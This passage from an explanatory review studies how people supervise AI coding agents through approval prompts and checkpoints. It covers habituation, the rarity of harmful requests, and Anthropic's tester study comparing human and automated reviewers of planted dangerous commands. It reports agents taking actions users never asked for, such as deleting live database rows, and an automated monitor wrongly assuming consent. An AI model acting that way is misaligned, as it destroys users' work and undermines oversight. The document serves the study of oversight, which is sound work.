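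Ignoring a prompt also has different consequences. When participants ignored the clean-up message, any unwanted software would have stayed on the computer. When a developer ignores an approval prompt, the action doesn't happen and the agent sits idle, which is inconvenient but safe. The danger is that a busy developer who needs the agent to continue will press Yes without reading. Nobody in the Chrome experiment had to answer the message to proceed, so we can't use the 87% who ignored it while copying a code to estimate how many would have approved a harmful action.

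An experiment could settle the question by adding a primary task to a simulation like Yan's, in which people supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions. Half of the prompts would arrive in the middle of a step and half just after one. The researchers could then compare each person's resumption lags and catch rates between the two timings.

### Later tests with phishing emails and phone permissions

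Direct replications of either experiment are hard to find. The closest later work concerns phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal money or passwords. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, report two online experiments in which people judged emails while remembering other information. The experiments had 977 participants in total, according to Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don’t mix, new study shows*. In one comparison, described in LeadingAge Ohio's *Beware Phishing Scams* (2025), people remembered either two digits or eight.

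mr-branding's *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025) reports that people were less accurate and less confident in their decisions when they had more to remember. The loss of accuracy agrees with the scanner experiment and suggests that the effect is not limited to recalling a memorised list of rules.

In another laboratory experiment, fifty students sorted emails on one screen while directing simulated trains on another, and they identified phishing no worse as the number of tracks rose from two to four. But every student worked with fewer tracks before more, so practice may have hidden the effect of the heavier load. The students also chose when to look at each email, and could have waited until the trains needed no attention. If that is why they coped, the result supports letting people choose when to answer a prompt.

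Lu and colleagues also found that a reminder reduced the harm from a heavier memory load. Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, gives the example "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts." The researchers explain the effect with the memory-for-goals model. A busy person's goal of finishing their work is highly active and crowds out the goal of checking for fraud, and the reminder brings that second goal back. The reminder helped more with emails that promised a reward than with those that threatened a loss, perhaps because threats already make people wary.

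Most harmful requests from an agent look more like the rewards, since approving them seems to advance the person's job and they contain no threat. A reminder might therefore help, particularly if a prompt has to interrupt the person, but it might lose its effect through habituation if it appeared with every request.

Requests can also be timed relative to the activity that needs them. In *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), 473 people tried mock-up phone apps that requested access to things such as the camera or contacts. Some apps made the request as soon as they opened, and others when the person reached the feature that used the permission. Half of the requests came with a reason.

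People said they would grant 74% of requests that came at the start without a reason, and 92% of those that came in context with one. They felt better informed when a request without a reason came in context. When requests included a reason, timing made no reliable difference to how informed people felt, but they were still more likely to grant requests that came in context.

None of these requests was designed to be harmful, so a higher approval rate doesn't show better judgement. It could even be a risk, because an agent's request nearly always arrives in the middle of a job the person wants done, usually with a description, and both features may make a harmful action look like a natural next step. The reasons in the apps seem to have worked partly without people taking them in, since only 49% of answers correctly recalled any part of a reason.

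The phone experiment did not vary how busy people were, so it does not test whether a prompt should wait for a breakpoint. It does show that "well timed" can mean either that a prompt's purpose is obvious when it arrives or that the prompt does not interrupt the person's own work. An agent's request to edit the file a person is typing in can have an obvious purpose and still interrupt them.

### When waiting helps both the work and the check

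Most ways of making prompts less disruptive can weaken the check. Cutting the text saves reading time but may remove the detail that would have revealed a problem, and asking less often leaves some actions without a human reviewer. Moving a prompt to a quieter moment keeps the same information and the same approvals, and the evidence suggests that people will recover from the interruption more easily and decide more accurately. They will probably also find it less annoying. *How to design browser security and privacy alerts* (2018) cites research in which alerts annoyed people most during complex tasks, and less when people were between tasks or waiting for something.

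The price is the agent's delay. The last section's rule weighed only the developer's time saved, s, against the agent's extra wait, w, multiplied by the cost of each second of idleness, c. Adding the value of a better decision gives

s + h × d × r > c × w

where h is the chance that the request is harmful, d is the reduction in the chance that the developer wrongly approves it, and r is the time, in seconds, that they would need to repair the damage.

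Suppose one request in 200 is harmful, and take d to be 0.141, the difference between the scanner experiment's interrupted condition and the one in which the warning came later. That may be too high, because participants had to keep rehearsing a code they could no longer see. With the earlier example's saving of 4.6 seconds and wait of 90 seconds, the results are:

| Time to repair a harmful action | Expected saving for the developer | Waiting pays if a minute of agent idleness costs less than |
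|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 s | 3 s |
| 2 hours | 9.7 s | 6 s |
| 40 hours | 106 s | 71 s |

If an action is easy to undo, the better decision gained by waiting hardly changes the calculation, so the prompt may as well appear soon. If the action could destroy a week's work, waiting is worthwhile even when a minute of the agent's time is as valuable as a minute of the developer's. If d were only a tenth as large, the saving in the last row would fall to about 15 seconds, so the case for a long wait depends heavily on an effect that nobody has measured with agents.

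On these assumptions, the most dangerous requests justify the longest waits. The 2018 review of browser alerts instead advises interrupting people immediately only for the most important warnings. That makes sense when harm is already under way, such as when malware is copying files. But an agent's action is blocked until someone approves it, so a delay usually leaves the danger unchanged and gives the person a better chance of noticing it. The exception is an action that prevents harm, such as shutting down a server that is leaking data, because delaying it does damage.

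A prompt can come when a developer has plenty of attention for the decision and still disrupt their work, for example by making them forget the last clean-up step of their own task.

People who supervise several agents may gain the most from better timing. If a second prompt arrives while they are still checking the first, they have to judge it while remembering the first agent's changes, much as participants in the scanner judged warnings while remembering a code. Delaying the second prompt until they finish the first check, as the last section suggested, should therefore improve both decisions.

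## What happens to scrutiny as prompts accumulate

Even a well-timed prompt may get little attention if it is the fiftieth of the day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. Most probably concern routine commands, so developers see nearly the same prompt repeatedly and seldom have a reason to refuse. The repetition of prompts and the rarity of harmful ones could each weaken scrutiny in a different way.

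### Repetition and rarity

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it through mental models. A person forms a model of a warning on first seeing it, and the brain automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely, without deciding to. The model weakens when the person goes a while without seeing the warning, so attention partly recovers. A visible change to the warning also brings attention back, because the warning no longer matches the model.

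Approval prompts encourage habituation because they have the same layout and differ mainly in a line or two of text. In one experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people remembered how they had answered earlier browser warnings and gave new ones the same answer, even when the risk had changed. In another, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed.

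The rarity of harmful requests can make people miss them, even if they read every request. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) briefly summarises research which found that people watching for a signal detect a smaller share of signals as they become rarer and as the watch goes on. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such judgements, helps explain the effect of rarity. It distinguishes between a person's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and the amount of evidence they need before they refuse.

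Suppose each request gives a reviewer an impression of danger. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score d, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should refuse any request that scores above

threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d

where p is the share of requests that are harmful. With d = 2, the results are:

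| Share of requests that are harmful | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 3.65 | 5% | 0.01% |

The reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones equally well in every row. As harm gets rarer, they need stronger evidence to refuse, because otherwise nearly all their refusals would be false alarms. The higher threshold makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If approving a harmful action is 199 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best threshold in the last row falls back to 1, and the reviewer should catch 84% of harmful actions. With agents, a wrong approval can destroy a database, while a needless refusal usually delays the work by only a few moments.

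The two problems may need different remedies. Changing how prompts look could counter habituation, but it would not make harmful requests any more common.

### Three weeks of permission warnings

Habituation starts early. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in visual-processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. People habituated less to a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time.

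Vance and colleagues then tracked habituation over a five-day working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour each day and rated the severity of warnings while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Each warning appeared four times a day.

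People looked at an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Overnight, they recovered roughly half of the day's decline. Within a day, the decline was about a third slower for changing warnings than for fixed ones, but overnight recovery was no greater. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) likewise reported in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that changing warnings kept their advantage throughout five days.

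People could look less at a familiar warning and still respond correctly, so Vance and colleagues tested behaviour in a second experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, students visited an app store on their own phones, installed three unfamiliar apps and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. They also knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions.

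The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings per weekday, and over a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

| | Warning always looked the same | Warning changed its appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 55 | 47 |
| Risky apps refused at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Risky apps refused after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

In the study's statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% when the warnings looked the same and by 1.2% when their appearance changed. Over 50 warnings, the odds would fall to 26% of their starting value with fixed warnings and 55% with changing ones. The students took about two weeks to see 50 warnings, but a coding agent can produce that many prompts in one session. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, though this estimate is imprecise.

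The decline may also have occurred because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, so it can't explain why the group with changing warnings did better. That argument addresses the 21-point gap at the end, but the 11-point fall among students whose warnings changed could still be due to habituation, false alarms or waning interest in the task.

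The students had a short list of forbidden permissions to look for, so paying attention was nearly enough to answer correctly. A developer who notices an agent's command may still not know what it does. Changing how prompts look would therefore probably help less with agents, though no study has yet tested such changes on agent prompts.

### Getting faster at returning to work

Frequent interruptions appear to have one benefit. In *The Effect of Frequent Versus Infrequent Interruptions on Primary Task Resumption*, Monk (2004) had 24 students do the video-recorder task and interrupted them with 5 seconds of aeroplane tracking, every 10 seconds for half of them and every 30 seconds for the others.

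| | Every 10 s | Every 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per programming task | 4.68 | 1.32 |
| Average resumption lag | 1.58 s | 2.07 s |
| Resumptions at the wrong step | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| Time on task, without the interruptions | 50.6 s | 54.2 s |

Students resumed half a second sooner when interruptions came more often, although Monk had expected frequent interruptions to do more harm. The differences in errors and time on task could be due to chance. Students who were interrupted more often still spent more time resuming in total, since 4.68 lags of 1.58 seconds add up to 7.4 seconds per task, compared with 2.7 seconds for the other group.

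Monk suggests that students who expected another interruption soon kept rehearsing their next step while they tracked the aeroplane. The tracking was easy and the interruptions came at regular intervals, so the students had attention to spare. This would be a bad habit during an approval prompt, because a developer who keeps their own code in mind will return to it sooner, but the divided attention could make them misjudge the agent's command.

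People might therefore get faster at returning to their own work but worse at checking the agent's. This is only an inference, because Monk did not report how accurately students followed the aeroplane. The gain in speed may also disappear when the interrupting task is hard. Monk cites an experiment by Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) in which people interrupted 12 times made slower and less accurate decisions in their main task than people interrupted 4 times.

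### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post, up from 93% in an earlier post. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

But an approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − p × c − (1 − p) × f

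where p is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the share of harmless requests that people refuse. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful. If the catch rate rose from 13.6% to 100%, the approval rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. A perfect reviewer and a careless one would look almost the same in Anthropic's logs.

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that when people disagree with an agent less often, they may be acquiescing more, or the agent may have improved. Anthropic's models did improve during this period, and the two posts may not cover the same users.

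Rejecting a plan need not show greater vigilance either. A developer may reject a harmless plan because they want a different design or have thought of another requirement. A plan also covers many actions, which gives them more to object to. If developers objected to each action in a plan as often as they refuse individual prompts, and these objections were independent, they would reject a plan of 16 actions 39% of the time:

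1 − 0.97^16 = 0.39

Reviewers may well read plans more carefully, since plans come up less often and set the direction of the work, but the two rejection rates don't prove it.

Users' settings are firmer evidence that many find the prompts tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. These figures don't show whether those users would have caught anything by reading the prompts.

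### One dangerous command in a coding session

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends measuring vigilance directly by planting known errors and seeing whether people catch them. Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

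Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused 6 that it allowed. These figures determine the rest of the table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
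| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either one had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer alone.

People were also less likely to catch the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. They refused 15% of the dangerous commands it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to identify as dangerous.

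The 89.6% figure combines answers that people and the reviewer gave separately, so it doesn't predict how well they would work together. Someone who saw only the few requests that the reviewer was unsure about might read each one more carefully, or less carefully because they knew the reviewer had already checked it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length. The testers' odds of refusal fell to about 26% of their early level, which matches the decline over 50 unchanging warnings in the app-store experiment. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic's figures are rounded and its prompts came within a single session, but it suggests that the size of the fall is plausible.

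Testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands that came early, which habituation during the session cannot explain. They may have brought habits from earlier work, failed to understand the commands or seen no reason to care.

### How far the tester study carries over

With so many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The conditions of the study are a bigger concern.

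Testers were working outside their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted everything. Someone who believes an environment is disposable can reasonably approve such a command. Practitioners report doing the same in their own work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention there. The testers' results may therefore underestimate how many people would refuse a dangerous command on a computer that held their own files.

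Other features of the study may have made people look more careful than they usually are. Testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas agents' real mistakes are often subtler.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random. If the command came at a set time, for example, people who approve quickly without reading would have seen more prompts by then, and the catch rate would appear to fall with the number of prompts even if nobody's attention had changed.

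The tester study also doesn't report how often people or the automated reviewer blocked harmless commands, so its comparison shows only which caught more harmful ones. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its employees' ordinary work.

The commands in the study may also have suited the reviewer. In a test described in the earlier post, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of those cases it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Some of the 52 were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do stop some harmful actions in real work. Anthropic wrote in the same post that switching to the automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

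Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that nobody had asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This agrees with the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved manually may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions are also not a random sample.

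Finally, Anthropic designed the study, chose what to report and had a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. Even allowing for these problems, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that most testers probably weren't reviewing carefully. But developers could refuse dangerous commands considerably more often in their own projects, so the figure is a poor estimate of that rate.

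### What other studies of agent users show

Independent studies indicate that people tire of prompts, but they provide much less evidence on how far the catch rate falls. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Yet 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

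If people do choose which requests to read in this way, skimming routine prompts is harmless and a high approval rate is to be expected. But most of the testers approved a command that should have stood out, which casts doubt on whether people read so selectively. Practitioners may be better at noticing such commands in their own work, or they may overestimate how often they do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. The reports show that tired users often stop the prompts altogether, which a study of how people answer prompts would miss. They can't show how often people approve harmful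 actions, because they only cover cases in which something went wrong.

Success can also reduce scrutiny, even without any prompts. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each do six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the available checks. People fixed 28 of these 71 defects. When they did not fix a defect, they still usually rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

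People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come in between. A visible failure may therefore make people more careful only briefly. However, the 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people, and overall, people fixed about the same share of defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

They also fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, 51% compared with 28% before. Scrutiny need not decline as checks accumulate if people find out what they missed. Approval prompts rarely provide this feedback, because a harmful action may go unnoticed for weeks.

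Dissanayake and colleagues studied checks of finished work, and people took several minutes over each one. Studies of requests before an action differ widely in how common the harmful ones were:

| Study | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
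| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warnings | 37% | 87%, falling to 55% |
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 14% |

People caught the smallest share of harmful requests where such requests were rarest, as the theory of rare targets predicts. But the studies also differed in their participants, the kinds of harm and what people had at stake, and none varied only how common harmful requests were.

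In another group in Yan's experiment, however, a model handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, so seven of the ten prompts were for harmful actions. These users saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, and a much larger share of their prompts were for harmful actions, yet they refused only 54% of the harmful actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few for habituation or rarity to affect scrutiny.

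Asking more often could reduce the total number of harmful actions that people catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a simulation in which safety first rose as an agent referred more actions to a reviewer, then fell as the reviewer tired. The simulation used 125 coding actions, with language models as the reviewers, and the paper calls for a study with real people.

The tester study gives a rough idea of when this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and people catch 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If harmful actions are spread evenly and the agent asks about all 100, people catch 11% of them. If it asks only about the 50 riskiest, people catch more than 11% as long as those 50 include at least 65% of the harmful actions. Even if those 50 included every harmful action, people would approve 83% of the harmful ones, so asking less often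 would not be enough to make this kind of review reliable.

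## Where in a long task the agent should stop for a check

People check less carefully as prompts accumulate, so an agent that takes dozens of steps should not ask for a check after each one. But if the person looks only at the end, a mistake in the second step may have spoiled everything after it. Researchers have used decision theory to work out where an agent should place its checkpoints.

### A rule for a single interruption

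Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed a rule for one decision at a time. Horvitz's program, LookOut, estimated from each email a person opened how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether they wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment without asking. It chose the option with the highest expected utility:

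expected utility = p × (utility if the person wants the action) + (1 − p) × (utility if they do not)

Here p is the probability that the person wants the action, and utilities run from 0 to 1. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

| | Person wants the action | Person does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act without asking | 1.0 | 0.0 |

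With these utilities, the program should do nothing when p is below 25%, ask the user when p is between 25% and 89%, and act without asking when p is above 89%.

Horvitz noted that the utilities depend on the person's attention, since an unwanted action is worse for someone absorbed in another task. Questions are also worse for someone who is concentrating. If concentration lowers the utility of each question by 0.2, the range in which the program should ask shrinks to between 50% and 67%. The program then asks less often, partly because it acts without asking on weaker evidence. That may be tolerable when the worst outcome is an unwanted calendar window, but if it is a deleted archive, every other outcome belongs near 1 on the utility scale, and the program should act without asking only when it is almost certain.

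*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to language-model agents, with separate penalties for interrupting, questioning, undoing mistakes and losing privacy. But the calculation evaluates each step separately, which is not enough when steps depend on each other. An agent that gets each of ten dependent steps right 90% of the time gets the whole task right 35% of the time. A check after step 3 stops later steps from building on a mistake and leaves fewer steps to search if something goes wrong later. Both benefits depend on where the next check comes, so the checkpoints have to be planned together.

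### The cycle of checking and repairing

Zhou and colleagues based such a plan on observing eight people as each supervised agents through five tasks. Seven disliked checking only at the end, and six were unsure when to look even when they could take over at any time. The agents' most common error was doing something different from what their activity list stated. In one case, the list gave 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

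When the result was wrong, people usually went through four stages:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** They went back to the beginning and inspected the steps one at a time until they found the first wrong one.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

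There were exceptions. Two people who knew the cooking game *Overcooked* well jumped straight to its key moments, and in two trials people fixed a document themselves because the errors were minor and unlikely to affect later steps.

The model simplifies this behaviour by assuming that a result is clearly right or wrong, that one mistake makes every later step wrong, and that people never need to revisit a step they have confirmed.

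### The expected time of a schedule

For any choice of checkpoints, the model gives the expected time to finish the task correctly:

T(i, j) = c(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [D(i, m) + f(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The symbols are:

- i is the last step the person has confirmed (0 at the start), and j is the step after which they check next.
- T(i, j) is the expected time from that point to the end of the task.
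- V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checkpoints. It is 0 once the person has confirmed the last step.
- c(j) is the time to confirm the result after step j.
- P(i, j) is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right, found by multiplying their accuracies.
- Σ means adding up the cases in which the first mistake is at step m, for each m from i + 1 to j. F(i, m) is the probability of each case.
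- D(i, m) is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, one by one.
- f(m) is the time to tell the agent how to correct step m.
- R(m, j) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.

The second term covers a check that finds nothing wrong, after which the person moves on to the next stretch. The bracket covers a check that finds a mistake. The person has then confirmed every step up to m − 1, so the calculation continues from there. The formula leaves out the agent's first run of each step, which takes the same time under every schedule.

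Trying every combination of checkpoints would take too long for a long task, so the algorithm works backwards. The person always checks after the last step, so the best plan from the second-to-last step is already known. The algorithm uses that result to find the best next checkpoint from the step before that, and so on back to the start. It stores the best next checkpoint for every step, so the agent can look up a new one if the person sends it back after a check. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the algorithm runs again on the remaining steps.

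### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, the agent gets each one right 85% of the time, and confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out correction time. Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not affect the best schedule, because people have to correct every mistake no matter when they find it.

1. Once the person has confirmed step 1, the only remaining checkpoint is at the end. V(1) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), which gives 1.53.
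2. From the start, the person could check only at the end. T(0, 2) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(0)) + 0.85 × 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1.53).
3. They could instead check after step 1 and again at the end. T(0, 1) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(0)).
4. V(0) is whichever of these two is smaller, which here is T(0, 2).

The table also gives the results for an agent that gets each step right only half the time.

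| Accuracy per step | Check only at the end | Check after step 1 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.39 | 2.96 |
| 50% | 8.25 | 8.00 |

The early checkpoint wastes time at 85% accuracy and saves a little at 50%. Comparing the two formulas shows why. If step 1 is right, the early checkpoint adds one confirmation. If step 1 is wrong, it saves the agent from having to redo step 2. If only step 2 is wrong, it saves the person from inspecting step 1 again. The early checkpoint is therefore worthwhile when

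p × c < (1 − p) × r + p × (1 − p) × d

where p is now the accuracy per step, and c, r and d are the times to confirm a result, redo a step and inspect a step. With all three equal to 1, the two schedules take the same time at an accuracy of 61.8%.

The model also uses the same failure rate for a corrected step as for the first attempt, which is pessimistic if the person explained the problem well. If every correction worked the first time and the repaired step didn't need another check, the totals at 50% would fall to 4.25 and 4.00, so the early checkpoint would still save a quarter of a unit.

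### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task, once with each schedule. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted mistakes that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock.

| | Shopping | Image editing | *Overcooked* |
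|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Accuracy per step used in the model | 87.5% | 91% | 93% |
| Time for the agent to redo a step | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time saved by the model's checkpoints | 17.4% | 7.5% | 15.6% |

People finished in 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds with a check only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. With the checkpoints, they spent more time confirming in total but 38% less on each confirmation, because they had fewer steps to consider each time. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing.

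The extra checkpoints cut the total time by about 29% when the mistake came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. When the mistake comes late, the earlier checks find nothing and the agent has little to redo.

Most participants (39 of 48, or 81%) preferred the extra checkpoints, while seven preferred to check only at the end. One participant said that with a single check at the end, they did not know which step to look at.

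The saving applies to runs that contained one planted mistake. At the accuracies used in the model, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and in those the extra checkpoints would only add time. Over a quarter would contain more than one mistake, and in those the checkpoints might save more than they did in the experiment. The average saving in real use could therefore be higher or lower.

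Participants may also not have experienced all of the time in these totals. Seven trials of about four minutes each would take nearly half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes. This suggests that the researchers calculated part of the agent's working time rather than making people wait through it.

People tried just one alternative, checking only at the end. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their model's schedule with checkpoints placed at random. Too few random checkpoints led to long repairs, and too many wasted time on confirmation. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checkpoints. When all steps are about equally reliable, most of the benefit seems to come from the number of checkpoints rather than their exact positions. Position should matter more when some steps are much riskier than others,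 and in another simulation the model placed more checkpoints around a group of unreliable steps.

### Why early checks matter most

Early mistakes often begin with a misunderstanding of what the person wants. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such misunderstandings reduce an agent's chance of success by removing a piece of information from its instructions and supplying it partway through the task. The results below are from tasks of 6 to 20 actions and show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

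| When the agent received the missing information | Goal missing | Input data missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Clarifying the goal 10% of the way through the task, which in tasks this short means at the first or second action, helped greatly, but by 70% it made no difference. In a set of coding tasks, clarification still helped late. Agents that learned the goal after 90% of the task succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% if they never learned it. In a set of office tasks, agents failed so often that timing had no clear effect.

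Agents did not reliably ask questions early enough. When they could ask, GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but designers need not rely on that. They can have the agent show its understanding of the goal before it starts, when the user can correct a misunderstanding in one sentence.

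### Agents that make fewer mistakes

The experiment used accuracies from agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. More accurate agents need fewer checkpoints. In a 16-step version of the image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step when accuracy was 70%, but only one checkpoint, at the end, when accuracy was 99%.

Agents' current accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured an error rate of 4.9% per step when GPT-6 Astra did chains of arithmetic with numbers of up to 16 digits. Without checks along the way, only about half of the 16-step chains ended with the right answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) found no errors in 640 choices when agents extracted prices from documents, calculated costs and chose suppliers.

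A schedule based on the 2025 accuracies would require too many checks in the second kind of task. The program that sets the schedule would therefore have to update its accuracy estimate for each kind of step, for example by raising it each time a person confirms a step and lowering it after each mistake. People also adjust their own checking as they gain confidence in an agent, but their impressions can be wrong. In the 48-person study, many participants expected shopping to need few checks because it looked easy, but agents often failed at it.

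### Missed mistakes and unequal harm

The model assumes that people notice every mistake at a checkpoint. But even in the study that inspired it, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that something was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself.

An early checkpoint is much less useful when people miss mistakes. In the two-step example at 50% accuracy, assuming people find every mistake at the end, a checkpoint after step 1 saves time only if they catch more than 75% of the mistakes there. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in finished work. If people also treat checked steps as correct, as in the model, they will later search for a missed mistake in the wrong place.

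Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they dealt with the defect. Only the last helps decide where a checkpoint belongs. In the 48-person study, 81% of participants agreed that the extra checkpoints reduced errors, but this is a measure of belief, and the published results do not give the share of mistakes participants caught. People may also check less thoroughly in real work. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they almost gave up reviewing when a delivery was due.

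The model also measures only time, so adding the wrong brand of paper to a shopping basket counts the same as booking a non-refundable flight on the wrong day if both take equally long to redo. Including repair work would change the schedule. In the two-step example at 85% accuracy, the early checkpoint becomes worthwhile if letting step 2 build on a mistake causes more than about 3.8 units of extra repair work.

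When deciding where to stop, Zhou and colleagues suggest counting lost money, risk and distress as well as the work of redoing steps. They also suggest requiring a checkpoint for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. If the damage couldn't be repaired, the person has to decide before the agent acts.

### The cost of returning to other work

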